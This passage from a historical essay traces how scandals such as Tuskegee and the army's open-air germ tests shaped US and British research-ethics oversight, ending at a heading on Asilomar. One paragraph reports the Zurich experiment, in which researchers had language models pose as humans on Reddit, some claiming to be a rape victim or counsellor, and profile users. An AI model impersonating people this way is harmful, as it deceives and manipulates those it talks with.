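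There is good evidence that the incidents shaped this law. A government policy paper from the same month, *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), lists the causes of the controversy, beginning with incidents in "testing, transportation, disposal and overseas storage". The law has provisions on each of these. The paper also lists the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and new arms control proposals abroad, and opposition to the war may have done as much as the sheep deaths to win votes for the law.

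The law did not cover the release of simulants, which later caused the scandal. It applied to warfare agents, and the army did not consider its simulants warfare agents. An army spokesman later defended the release of one bacterium on this ground, saying it merely "mimics characteristics of a biological material". Congress could hardly have closed the gap deliberately, since the army had briefed only a handful of its members on the city tests.

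Six days after the law passed, President Nixon renounced biological warfare and limited American research to defence. The releases over cities stopped that year. There had been no public outcry, because almost nobody knew about them.

### The disclosures of 1976 and 1977

The tests became public in stages. In 1975, a Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies heard testimony about the test in the New York subway. In 1976, *Newsday* reported on tests in San Francisco and several other places, and said a hospital patient may have died as a result. About eight tests were known by then. On 8 March 1977, army officials disclosed the full programme to a Senate health subcommittee. *Army Conducted 239 Secret, Open-Air Germ Warfare Tests* (Wilson, 1977) reported the disclosure in the *Washington Post* the next day. According to *Operation Bacterium* (Cole, 1985), the military witnesses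 insisted the tests had been safe and would not rule out doing more.

Edward Kennedy, who had pressed the health department for regulations in 1973, chaired the subcommittee. The US Senate's *Biological Testing Involving Human Subjects by the Department of Defense, 1977* (1977) records its second hearing, on 23 May. Senator Richard Schweiker, a Pennsylvania Republican, asked four scientists whether any simulant was safe. None knew of a live organism that was. They explained that a microbe that is harmless on the skin may be dangerous deep in the lungs, and that any large city contains people with weakened defences.

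Schweiker also asked what Congress should do. A proposal in the House of Representatives would have required the military to inform local officials before any open-air test in a populated area. J. M. Joseph, who ran Maryland's public health laboratories, thought this should certainly be done. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, worried about the proposal. He said that requiring informed consent "would totally rule out any larger-scale testing", since nobody can get the consent of a whole city. A law requiring only health officials' approval would imply that such tests were acceptable, and he feared this would weaken the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. He also thought the tests had been "idle exercises" that had not made the country any safer.

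Congress passed a law that took effect on 30 July 1977, less than five months after the army's disclosure. It required the Defense Department to give congressional committees an account of its chemical and biological tests on human subjects and to notify local civilian officials. The US Code's summary of the law does not mention consent.

The link between scandal and law is closer here than in 1969 or 1997. The law came within months, dealt with the same practice, and provided for local notification, which answered the complaint that the army had deceived city governments. But it restrained an activity that had ended eight years earlier, and its limits were weaker than the scientists had advised. One likely reason is that Kennedy's subcommittee did not have jurisdiction over defence testing. Schweiker told the witnesses that such testing belonged to the Armed Services Committees and that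 his colleagues could approach it only as a matter of public health and the protection of human subjects.

### The radiation inquiry and the ban of 1997

The tests returned to public attention in the 1990s because of a different scandal. In January 1994, after newspapers reported that government-funded doctors had injected patients with plutonium, the Clinton administration set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which worked until 1995. The committee's job included investigating intentional releases of radiation into the environment as well as experiments on patients. Such releases over populated areas raise the same problem as the army's bacteria, because the people downwind don't know they are being exposed.

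The committee's subject was radiation, but Congress also examined chemical and biological tests. At a House hearing in September 1994, Conahan said that these and the radiological tests had used hundreds of thousands of people. Military rules in force as early as 1953 had generally required researchers to tell volunteers about the risks, but researchers had not always done so. Those rules would not have helped the residents of San Francisco, who had not volunteered. The Centers for Disease Control had recently reviewed zinc cadmium sulfide and judged harm very unlikely, but a defence spending bill provided $1 million to study it further.

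In November 1997 Congress replaced the notification law with a prohibition, still in force as section 1520a of title 50 of the US Code. The Secretary of Defense may not test a chemical or biological agent on a civilian population or any human subject, except for peaceful purposes such as medicine and research, for protection against chemical and biological weapons, or for law enforcement. Even then, the department must get informed consent from every subject in advance, send its plans to the Armed Services Committees, and wait 30 days before testing.

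The exceptions are broad. The army had always said its city tests were for protection against biological weapons, so the second exception might well have covered them. But the consent requirement would have stopped them, for the reason Meselson gave twenty years earlier. A similar 1998 provision, also in the US Code, extends the prohibition to every federal officer and employee, though it allows whatever the international ban on chemical weapons allows.

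Both laws still depend on the definition of a biological agent as an organism or substance "capable of causing" disease, damage to food or equipment, or harm to the environment. *Serratia* would now qualify, but the army believed it was harmless in 1950, and a microbe that everyone currently believes to be harmless would not qualify. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security released a common bacterium in the Boston subway to test sensors. It told the public beforehand and said that there was no danger.

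It is hard to say how much the 1994 revelations contributed to the 1997 ban. The ban came three years later, which is long for a policy window, and it covers chemical and biological agents but not radiation, the subject of the scandal. The hearings may have helped by putting the old tests back on the record.

### Whether the tests led to the Belmont Report

The tests became a scandal shortly before the Belmont Report appeared in 1979, but too late to explain why Congress wanted such a report. In July 1974, the National Research Act created the Commission and gave it the task of identifying ethical principles. The subway testimony came a year later and the *Newsday* story two years later.

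The disclosures could still have influenced what the Commission wrote, because it sat until September 1978. The best evidence for this is that Schweiker asked Meselson at the May 1977 hearing whether the Commission would be "a logical place" to write protections for people exposed to military tests. Meselson asked whether he meant outdoor testing, then talked about informed consent and the biological weapons treaty. None of the four witnesses took up the suggestion, and the law Congress passed in July relied on congressional committees and local officials instead. The commissioners presumably read about the tests in the newspapers, but there is no sign that the tests changed their work.

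The case for influence in the other direction is stronger. After Tuskegee, Congress had a subcommittee on protecting human subjects, and its members and witnesses used informed consent as their standard. When the army's secret tests became public, Kennedy and Schweiker treated them as a problem of research ethics, although the army denied that it had done any research on people.

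## The Belmont Report and the Common Rule

A regulation called the Common Rule governs federally funded research on people at American universities. Its ethical basis is the Belmont Report, a statement of principles that the National Commission published in 1979. The regulation would stop a second Tuskegee study, but it probably would not cover the spraying of San Francisco because of how it defines a human subject.

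The Commission had other causes besides Tuskegee. Norman Fost, a paediatrician who helped it draft guidelines on fetal research, told the Department of Health and Human Services in a 2004 interview that, as best he remembered, Congress created it mainly to deal with some "explosive" studies on fetuses, and somebody then suggested a broader review. He called the publicity over Tuskegee "the other critical factor". Fost was speaking from memory thirty years later, and fetal research was his own part of the work, but his account fits the way senators used Tuskegee to raise other concerns about medicine.

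### Three principles and what follows from them

The commissioners worked out the principles at a four-day meeting in February 1976 at the Smithsonian's Belmont conference centre, and then in monthly discussions. *The Belmont Report* starts by separating research from practice, because only research needs committee review. It defines practice as interventions that are designed solely to help a particular patient and have a reasonable expectation of success, and research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to "generalizable knowledge".

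The Belmont Report distinguishes research from treatment by purpose, not risk. A surgeon who tries a radically new operation on one patient is not doing research, though the commissioners wanted hospitals to make surgeons test such innovations formally at an early stage. A doctor who keeps systematic records to learn which of two ordinary treatments works better is doing research. The commissioners thought a committee should review any activity that contains an element of research.

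The Belmont Report's first principle, respect for persons, requires researchers to treat people as capable of making their own decisions and to protect those who are less able to. Researchers apply it through informed consent, which the commissioners divided into information, comprehension and voluntariness. They thought research subjects should be told more than patients normally are, because volunteers take on risks they have no need to take. They let researchers withhold information only if the study could not work otherwise, the undisclosed risks were no more than minimal, and there was a plan to debrief people where appropriate. They also said researchers should never hide a risk to win someone's cooperation and should always answer direct questions truthfully.

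Beneficence, the second principle, combines a duty to do no harm with a duty to maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms. A committee should apply it by assessing risks and benefits systematically, which includes separating how likely a harm is from how bad it would be and asking whether the study needs human subjects at all. Risks to subjects normally carry special weight, but the commissioners accepted that benefits to other people could sometimes justify them. They also wrote that "brutal or inhumane treatment of human subjects is never morally justified."

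The third principle, justice, concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits, and it is applied through fair selection of subjects. A committee should ask whether researchers chose poor people, minorities or prisoners for reasons related to the problem being studied, or because they were easy to reach and manipulate. The commissioners discussed Tuskegee under this heading, pointing out that syphilis was not confined to rural Black men. They therefore saw the scandal as a case of unfair selection too, whereas the government's 1973 inquiry had mostly described it as a failure to obtain consent.

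The Belmont Report does not rank its principles. Fost admired the Report but doubted that it had much practical influence, because the principles conflict in almost every controversial case and a board still has to decide how to balance them. He also joked that few people had read it. His doubts apply equally to proposals for a Belmont Report for AI.

### How the principles became regulation

Unlike most of the Commission's reports, the Belmont Report did not recommend specific administrative action. Instead, the commissioners asked the department to adopt the whole report as a statement of policy. The department issued the binding rules separately. It revised its 1974 regulations in 1981, and a third version became the Common Rule in 1991, when 15 other departments and agencies adopted its core, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human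 Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026).

The current Common Rule, reproduced in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), applies to research on human subjects that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. Research usually comes under the rule through federal funding. A university that wants a federal grant for such research must promise in writing to follow the rule and certify that a board has approved any study that isn't exempt. A company that pays for its own research is generally outside the rule, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate requirements for trials of the medical products it regulates. Agency heads have the final say on whether the rule covers an activity, but their judgment must be consistent with the Belmont principles, which gives the Report a small legal role of its own.

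The Common Rule defines research much as the Commission did, as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains information through "intervention or interaction with the individual" and then uses or studies it, or obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information. Intervention includes changing a person's surroundings for research purposes, and interaction includes any communication with the subject.

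Before approving a study, an institutional review board (IRB) must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits and the importance of the knowledge expected from the study. It must also find that the selection of subjects is fair, and that the researchers will obtain and document informed consent unless the board properly waives this. Where appropriate, it must check the plans for monitoring safety and protecting privacy. Subjects who are easy to pressure, such as children and prisoners, need additional safeguards.

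A board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. University officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they can't approve one that it has rejected.

The board can waive consent if the study involves no more than minimal risk, meaning the risk people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations. It must also be impracticable to carry out the study without the waiver, the waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, and the researchers must inform the subjects afterwards whenever appropriate.

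These criteria only partly answer Katz and colleagues' 1973 complaint that the standards were vague. Boards must still weigh risk against the importance of the knowledge, and the approval criteria omit the Commission's absolute rule against brutal treatment. A board has firmer grounds to refuse a study when researchers lie to their subjects, because the consent requirement applies no matter how valuable the knowledge is.

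### Four projects under the rule

The Common Rule covers projects that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates as research and that involve human subjects as the rule defines them.

| Project | Federal connection | Human subjects | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuskegee study | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| San Francisco spraying, 1950 | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Facebook emotional-contagion experiment, published 2014 | No | Yes | No |
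| University of Zurich experiment on Reddit, disclosed 2025 | No | Yes | No |

The Tuskegee study easily passes both tests, because federal employees examined living men, whose names they knew, to learn what syphilis did to them. A board that applied the criteria honestly would have to reject the study, since the doctors deceived the men and the danger was far too great for a waiver of consent.

The San Francisco test also had a federal sponsor, and the Defense Department is one of the agencies that HHS gives as examples in the text. Releasing bacteria over a city also looks like a change to people's surroundings for research purposes. But the researchers must use the intervention to obtain information about individuals, and the army wanted to learn how a cloud spreads. So its 1977 argument that the residents were bystanders would probably still work under the Common Rule. If army doctors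 had followed up the people who breathed the bacteria, those people would probably have become human subjects, so the army was in a better legal position because it never checked whether anyone fell ill.

The army could also argue that the current Common Rule does not cover tests of biological agents on civilians, because the rule excludes "authorized operational activities" in support of defence and lets each agency decide what those are. The main legal obstacle to repeating such tests is a separate ban passed in 1997.

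For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether moods spread from person to person. It left out some posts with positive words for one group and some with negative words for another. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words themselves. The users did not know about the experiment, and many were angry when a scientific journal published the results in June 2014.

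The rule then in force (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) included among human subjects people about whom a researcher obtained data through intervention or interaction. Changing what people read to measure what they write fits that description. But Facebook ran the experiment itself, without federal money. Cornell University, where one of the authors worked, decided that its IRB did not need to review the project because its researchers had only used results Facebook had already collected. Cornell first announced that the Army Research Office had helped pay for the study, then corrected this. If the Army had helped pay, the experiment would probably have needed IRB approval, even though users' experience would have been the same.

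A board might well have approved the experiment. It could have judged that a week of slightly gloomier posts posed minimal risk and waived consent, perhaps on condition that Facebook told people afterwards. If the Common Rule had applied, someone outside the research team would have had to decide this in advance, but many of the critics wanted more than that.

The Zurich researchers studied whether AI could change people's minds. In late 2024 and early 2025 they used language models to post more than a thousand comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with their opinions. The accounts pretended to be human, and some claimed to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, the researchers had a model guess the user's age, sex and politics from earlier posts. The forum's moderators, whose rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, revealed the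 experiment in April 2025. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.

Replying to people and recording whether they change their minds counts as interaction under the rule, so the forum's users were human subjects. But the researchers worked for a Swiss university without American federal support. The Common Rule applies to federally supported research abroad, but it doesn't protect Americans from foreign researchers without that support. The University of Zurich's ethics committee had advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, though its advice was not binding. In this case the committee differed from an American IRB mainly in its power, since an IRB could have refused approval.

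Congress and the department had dealt with a scandal in which the government was the researcher, and they tied the protections to government funding. That condition made sense for Tuskegee, but it does not cover a company that experiments on its own customers.

### Why boards ignore long-range effects

Under the approval criteria, a board weighing risks should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". HHS gives the effects of research on public policy as an example. This instruction would matter for AI research even if a board had jurisdiction.

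If researchers at an American university proposed the Zurich experiment, its review board would consider whether the comments might upset the forum's users or reveal anyone's identity. The comparison of risks and benefits would be lopsided, because the board could count the importance of the knowledge in the study's favour but would have to ignore the possibility that a political campaign might later use the findings to manipulate millions of voters.

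The instruction has a reasonable defence. A local committee cannot easily predict how others will use a finding, and without this limit it could reject a study of welfare or policing because its members disliked the likely political consequences. The Belmont Report took a wider view and said that risks and benefits may affect "society at large". But it gave the duty to consider longer-term effects to the members of that society, and did not assign it to university committees.

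The instruction excludes only harm from applying the knowledge, and does not excuse an experiment that directly injures people nearby. But the main criteria refer to "risks to subjects", so they do little to protect bystanders who don't count as subjects. The residents of San Francisco would also have little protection under them.

### How social science came under medical rules

The history of social science provides a clear example of lock-in, in which a rule's scope can outlast the reasons for it. Here the reasons were weak from the start. Schrag went through the officials' papers and found that the officials did think about the social sciences, "just not very hard". Some researchers believe that scandals in social science helped produce the regulations, and a widely used IRB training course teaches this.

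The first order on committee review, in February 1966, was about medical research. Dael Wolfle, who helped write the recommendation behind it, later said he and his colleagues had certainly not meant it to cover surveys and questionnaires. James Shannon, the director of the NIH, disagreed. He thought a behavioural scientist who asked an insecure person about sex was more likely to cause trouble than a doctor with a needle. There was also some political pressure. In 1965 a congressional inquiry into invasions of privacy looked at personality tests, and its members asked the Public Health Service to make sure people took them voluntarily.

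In June 1966 the NIH consulted social scientists, who foresaw many of the later complaints. The sociologist Gresham Sykes reported their fears that institutions would interpret the policy too strictly, that committees would judge fields they did not understand, and that academic factions would use review against their rivals. The social scientists also worried that a committee could become a rubber stamp. The anthropologist Margaret Mead rejected the whole idea: "Anthropological research does not have subjects." The Society for the Study of Social Problems suggested national panels of experts as an alternative to the committees.

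That December the Service extended review to the social sciences anyway, but it said that only the riskiest projects would need thorough scrutiny and that many surveys might not require fully informed consent. By 1968 its staff were looking for wording that would let them avoid collecting formal assurances from the YMCA and parent-teacher associations.

The Senate hearings after Tuskegee were mostly about medicine, but concern about behaviour modification led the senators to write "behavioral research" into their bill. Schrag thinks this wording later helped bring all kinds of social science under the rules. The Belmont commissioners, however, declined in a footnote to make any policy on "social experimentation", because its problems might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioral research, and left it to a later body.

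Social research can still cause harm. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* gives the example of Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, in which volunteers believed they were giving other people severe electric shocks, and many became visibly distressed. A committee might have improved those experiments. But officials mostly worked from hypothetical dangers, and they borrowed a remedy from medicine without studying what social scientists did or considering other remedies.

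The Common Rule's standard elements of informed consent still include "alternative procedures or courses of treatment", which makes little sense in an interview about voting. In the 2017 revision, officials excluded oral history, journalism, biography and similar work about specific individuals from the definition of research, half a century after social scientists had objected.

### The shutdowns of 1998 to 2001

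The wording of the Common Rule hardly changed between 1991 and 2017, but officials began enforcing it much more severely in the late 1990s. Scott Alexander's 2023 review of a book by Simon Whitney, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, dates the start of the change to 1998, when a patient died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University and the government shut down the university's research. A forum post, *Astralcodexten IRB history error*, found that the review had merged two separate episodes.

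The first began in June 1998, when the HHS Inspector General reported after an audit that the boards had too many studies to review and too many conflicts of interest to protect people reliably. The federal Office for Protection from Research Risks, run by Gary Ellis, responded by stopping more than 1,000 studies at veterans' hospitals in March 1999 over violations of informed consent. In May it halted all research on people at Duke University Medical Center for four days.

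Jesse Gelsinger, 18, died that September in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and his death brought wider scrutiny of the system. In June 2000 a new Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), under Greg Koski, replaced Ellis's office. Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer in the Johns Hopkins asthma study, died on 2 June 2001. On 19 July Koski's office suspended all federally funded research on human subjects at Johns Hopkins.

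The Johns Hopkins suspension was plainly a response to a death. The Duke suspension came before both deaths and followed an official report on how the system was working, so neither death is needed to explain why the crackdown began. Gelsinger's death may still have made it politically harder to relax enforcement afterwards.

The suspensions frightened other universities. Alexander, following Whitney, says some penalties were for trivial faults, such as Duke's failure to document that enough board members had attended meetings. Universities hired professional administrators to make sure their paperwork was in order. Northwestern University's IRB staff grew from two people in the late 1990s to 45 in 2007.

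This complicates the idea that Tuskegee locked in an oppressive system. Whitney regards the years from 1974 to 1998 as something of a golden age, when boards could be annoying but mostly used good sense. On that account, the law written after the scandal was tolerable for more than twenty years. But it created an office with the power to stop a whole university's research, and later officials used that power in a way few people in 1974 could have foreseen.

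### Whether review costs lives

Whitney is a doctor and lawyer who served on Stanford's IRB for two years. In *From Oversight to Overkill*, he argues that the stricter system prevents perhaps a handful of deaths in a decade and causes tens of thousands, because it delays low-risk research that would have improved treatment. He blames the pressures on boards more than their members.

Whitney's best example, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, is ISIS-2, a 1980s trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Doctors could already give or withhold these drugs as they saw fit, but they needed a committee's permission to test which choice was right. British regulators told doctors to ask for consent and use common sense about how. Harvard's IRB required patients to read and sign a four-page form during a heart attack. Relative to population, the United States recruited patients about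 a hundred times more slowly than Britain. The treatment cut deaths almost by half, and Whitney estimates that the slow recruitment delayed the result by six months and led to about 6,000 deaths.

The comparison between the two countries is persuasive because their doctors were running the same trial of the same drugs, though some of the gap could have had other causes, such as American doctors' fear of lawsuits. The estimate of 6,000 deaths, or about 1,000 a month, is less certain than the delay. It assumes that doctors would have changed their practice six months earlier if they had known the result six months earlier, but doctors often take longer to act on new results.

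In another case, Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins was testing whether nurses in Michigan's intensive care units could get doctors to follow a safety checklist, with steps such as hand-washing. The university's IRB had exempted the study from certain privacy restrictions. OHRP disagreed and halted it, demanding consent from every patient, doctor and nurse, although most of the patients were unconscious. Officials gave way about six months later, after the surgeon and writer Atul Gawande took the case to the press. The checklist saved an estimated 1,500 lives during the study. Here bad publicity led officials to loosen a rule, whereas scandals are usually expected to lead to stricter ones.

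Alexander adds a small case from his own hospital, which screened patients for bipolar disorder with a questionnaire. He wanted to record how often its results matched the doctors' later diagnoses. The review board required signatures in pen, but the psychiatric ward allowed patients only pencils. He and his colleagues gave up after about fifty hours of training, paperwork and argument, followed by a demand for 27 changes. The project would not have exposed patients to anything new, but it counted as research because its purpose was to learn something general. The Belmont Report's distinction between research and practice makes this sort of result possible, though a sensible board could have avoided it.

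Defenders of the boards reply that the system works. In *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, the paediatric cardiologist Michael White argues that the scarcity of recent abuses shows that the regulations have made harm to subjects less likely. He concedes that boards can fail and that researchers remain responsible for their subjects. This evidence fits his claim but can't establish it, because attitudes changed over the same years and researchers came to fear lawsuits and reporters, so abuses might have become rarer without the boards. Harm can also continue without a scandal, as it did for forty years in the Tuskegee study.

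Whitney's estimate of the deaths that boards prevent has a similar weakness, because nobody can count the dangerous studies that researchers never proposed because they knew a board would refuse. Counting deaths also leaves out much of what the rules are for. Far fewer men died of syphilis in the Tuskegee study than the 6,000 deaths Whitney attributes to the delay of one heart trial, but most people would still think deceiving the participants for forty years was a grave wrong. That supports reviewing studies like Tuskegee but does little to justify the treatment of Alexander's questionnaire.

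There is little direct evidence on whether boards protect people. A good test would compare similar studies with and without review, but neither White nor Whitney bases an argument on one, and it would be hard to arrange because federally funded studies need approval unless exempt. Gelsinger and Roche both died in studies that boards had approved, so review does not reliably catch a dangerous design. But two deaths are weak evidence about the average effect of review on a very large number of volunteers.

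The evidence about consent forms is stronger, and it is discouraging. Whitney cites an experiment by Lasagna and Epstein in which people who read a short form listing only the major risks scored twice as well on a comprehension test as people who read a long one. In a survey of 144 research subjects, most described the form as protection for the scientist and the institution. A procedure meant to respect people's choices may therefore leave them less informed when institutions also use it to protect themselves from lawsuits.

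Fost's position in 2004 fell between the two camps and seems the most convincing. He thought that research needed oversight and that sick people were often safer in a well-run study than in ordinary care. But he told HHS that boards spent far too much time documenting their compliance with minor rules, work that had "reached diminishing returns". Boards could have spent that time on measures that protected people. He also pointed out that the rule had neglected adults with dementia or mental illness, for whom repeated proposals had failed to win agreement.

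### The revision of 2017

The government eventually revised the Common Rule without a scandal forcing it to. According to the Congressional Research Service, it did so partly because more research used stored data and tissue samples, often from people the researchers never met. Officials also wanted to reduce delay and paperwork.

HHS asked for comments on possible changes to the Common Rule in July 2011, proposed a new text in September 2015 and published the final rule on 19 January 2017. After two postponements, most of it became compulsory in January 2019, seven and a half years after the first notice. In 1973 and 1974, under threat from Congress, the department had moved from a draft to final regulations in less than eight months.

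The revision addressed some of Whitney's complaints. It exempted brief, harmless behavioural experiments on adults who agree to take part, and ended the automatic yearly review of many low-risk studies. Consent forms must now begin with a concise summary of the most important facts. Most studies that span several American institutions need approval from only one board. Researchers can also ask people for "broad consent" to future studies of their data or tissue, so they don't have to find everyone again for each new project.

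The final rule left out the boldest proposals for extending protection. In 2011, The Scientist reported that one proposal would have applied the rule to every study at an institution receiving government funding, whoever paid for the study. Another would have required consent for follow-up research on tissue, even after names had been removed. The rule still covers a study only if the federal government is involved in it, and it still excludes research on non-identifiable data and tissue. The first proposal would not have covered Facebook's own laboratory, though it might have made Cornell examine its part in the experiment more closely.

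When the 2015 draft came out, the advocacy group Public Citizen issued a statement headed *HHS Proposal Leaves Many Human Subjects at Risk*, which called the draft a "mixed bag". Some critics thought the rule protected too few people, while others thought it obstructed too much research. The revision did more for the second group.

The agencies did not all update their rules at the same time. eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research* shows that the Justice Department's regulations still had the pre-2018 wording in July 2026. The FDA proposed in 2022 to align its rules with the revised Common Rule but had not finished by April 2026. A rule that many agencies share is hard to replace because each of them has to act.

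The revision does include one safeguard against lock-in, which requires agencies to reconsider what counts as identifiable information at least every four years and to consult experts on new ways of identifying people. AI has made these reviews more pressing because it can help re-identify people in data without names. The Congressional Research Service also lists as an open question for policymakers whether the rule adequately protects people whose private information researchers use to develop AI.

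HHS now plans another revision, again without a scandal prompting it. The department says the framework "no longer reflects the realities of modern research" (quoted in Gill 2026, *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*). Gill, a critic of the plan, expects it to weaken protection for vulnerable people by redefining undue influence. Avi Blizovsky (2026) reports in the Hebrew science site Hayadan that the department wants wider exemptions for some low-risk studies and more freedom to make trivial changes to approved ones. The department acknowledges that some research would get less oversight. As of early October 2026 it had not published the wording of the new exemptions, so it was unclear which studies would escape review.

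## Oversight without a scandal in British hospitals and genetic engineering

Officials revised the Common Rule in 2017 without a scandal, and people have also created new oversight without one. British hospitals began setting up research ethics committees in the late 1960s because of a condition attached to American grants. In 1974, biologists paused some of their own experiments although nobody had been hurt.

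### Two predictions about British hospitals

Many writers on research ethics believe that the rules for review committees stay much the same for years, until a scandal frightens officials into tightening them quickly. Political scientists call this general pattern of long stability and sudden change punctuated equilibrium. Hedgecoe (2016) tested this view on the ethics committees of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) in *Scandals, Ethics and regulatory change in biomedical research*. If the view is right, most changes to ethics review should follow scandals, and scandals should lead to changes.

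Hedgecoe read minutes, letters and memos from the National Archives and from the Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors. He also interviewed 21 people, nine of them civil servants or politicians who had shaped the system. He used these sources because most earlier accounts relied on published material, from which historians can learn little about officials' reasons. A department may well mention a recent scandal when it announces rule changes it was going to make anyway.

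### Changes that no scandal caused

The British committees began as a response to the US Surgeon General's 1966 order. Researchers at University College London asked their colleague Max Rosenheim, then president of the Royal College, to work out proposals for Britain. In July 1967 the College recommended that a group of doctors approve every clinical study in a hospital. By 1971 there were 238 committees, covering all the teaching hospitals and 70% of the others.

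Hedgecoe seems right to treat this as one institution copying another under pressure. But the American order was probably in part a reaction to the Brooklyn cancer injections, so the scandal may have indirectly influenced British hospitals. Britain also had its own whistleblower, the doctor Maurice Pappworth, whose work led to the founding of the Patients' Association. Hedgecoe concedes in a footnote that this is one of the few cases in which a public scandal influenced the British debate.

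For the next twenty years the system grew by layering, in which officials add new rules to old ones without replacing them. In 1973 the College gave more detailed advice on who should sit on committees and what they should review. In 1975 the health department suggested that committees find lay members through the new local bodies that represented patients. The College published guidelines in 1984 and revised them in 1990. No single step mattered much, but together they turned a loose recommendation into a national system. The department resisted more drastic changes. In 1977 the Patients' Association drafted a bill to require written consent for medical research, with penalties of three months in prison or a £500 fine. The department thought it "too restrictive", and Parliament never debated it.

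The government took charge of the committees in 1991, when the department issued guidelines known as the Red Book. Researchers had complained for years that committees gave different answers about the same study, and Conservative ministers wanted to reduce the power of the medical profession. A former civil servant who helped draft the guidelines told Hedgecoe that the department had also heard that a consultant was letting trainee doctors examine anaesthetised women without their consent. Edwina Currie, a junior health minister, called this indecent assault and threatened to go to the police. Officials wrote guidance on consent to treatment, then used it as an opening to ask for the same in research. One eminent doctor protested that patients would refuse if they knew what doctors wanted to do.

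This episode fits Hedgecoe's argument less well than the rest, because an abuse helped bring about the Red Book. But the abuse involved treatment, not research, and according to the civil servant, the department learned of it privately. If that one recollection is accurate, officials responded to a harm that the press had not exposed.

The next reform made research easier. Until 1997, a researcher running a trial in many hospitals had to apply to a committee at each one. From then on, a single regional committee could approve any study at more than four sites. One interviewee said that the minister saw drug research as "a good money-spinner". Consumers for Ethics in Research, a group that advised people taking part in studies, had helped to draw up the plan but found the result so favourable to researchers that it asked for its name to be removed from the report.

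### Scandals that changed little

The second prediction fits the evidence less well. In July 1984 Phillip Jones, a 21-year-old medical student in Cardiff, died of aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. Nine months earlier he had been a healthy volunteer in a trial of Roche's drug midazolam. A volunteer in a Dublin trial had also died, and the Health Secretary asked for advice. The Royal College proposed that government scientists review such trials independently, because most ethics committees lacked the expertise. The Medicines Commission, which then licensed drugs, took up some of the College's ideas, such as compensation for injured volunteers, but did not provide for independent scientific review. It rejected legal regulation and recommended "a better system of self-regulation".

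Between 1989 and 1993, doctors in North Staffordshire tested whether newborn babies with breathing difficulties did better in incubators with lower air pressure. Some parents later complained that they had not known their children were in an experiment. An official panel recommended new national guidance on how the NHS should run research, and the Department of Health published it in 2001. The panel's members wrote that they had known the department was already working on the guidance, so the scandal did not start the work, though it may have sped it up. Most accounts still treat the guidance as a result of the scandal.

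The strongest evidence against Hedgecoe's argument is the discovery that hospitals, mainly in Liverpool, had kept the organs of dead children for decades without telling their parents. At Alder Hey children's hospital, the pathologist Dick van Velzen had requested most of the organs for research. An inquiry reported in 2001, and Parliament passed the Human Tissue Act in 2004. Hedgecoe accepts that the scandal led to the Act, but he doesn't count the Act as a change to ethics review, because it covers far more than research and is only one of several laws that committees must interpret. He admits that this judgment depends partly on one's sense of scale.

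A study of ethics committees can fairly leave out Alder Hey, but the case plainly counts for anyone asking whether scandals lead to laws. Perhaps scandals matter most when a change needs legislation, since civil servants can revise their own guidelines at any time. The American committees likewise became a legal requirement only after Tuskegee.

Hedgecoe confines his conclusion to the NHS and warns against assuming that other countries' systems change in the same way. He also accepts other scholars' finding that scandals transformed how Britain regulates doctors who treat patients. He suggests that these doctors had an implicit bargain with the public that a scandal could break, whereas medical researchers are not a single profession and never had such a bargain.

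### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism, join it to DNA from another and put the result into a bacterium, which copied it every time it divided. They called the joined DNA recombinant. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to try this with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned him to object, because the bacterium involved, *E. coli*, lives in the human gut and nobody could be sure what it would do there with the virus's genes. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed putting the virus's DNA into the bacterium.

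Earlier incidents gave some grounds for the worry. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, apparently without causing cancer, and the NIH had dedicated a laboratory building to researchers who had died of diseases they caught at work. But the public was not demanding action. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson 1991), written by the NIH's director from 1975 to 1981, describes how the alarm spread among specialists. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer revealed that he and Stanley Cohen had joined DNA carrying resistance to two different antibiotics. Two listeners asked for a discussion of the dangers. The next morning, after about half an hour, the scientists still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the matter, and to publish their letter.

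The Academy put Berg in charge. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, published in July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria or in other viruses. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting.

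The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes the pause in recombinant DNA research as the first time scientists in any discipline had voluntarily halted experiments in a new field. Berg later wrote that universities and companies everywhere observed the pause. He is not a neutral witness, but Fredrickson also writes that the scientists stopped.

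### What the Asilomar meeting decided

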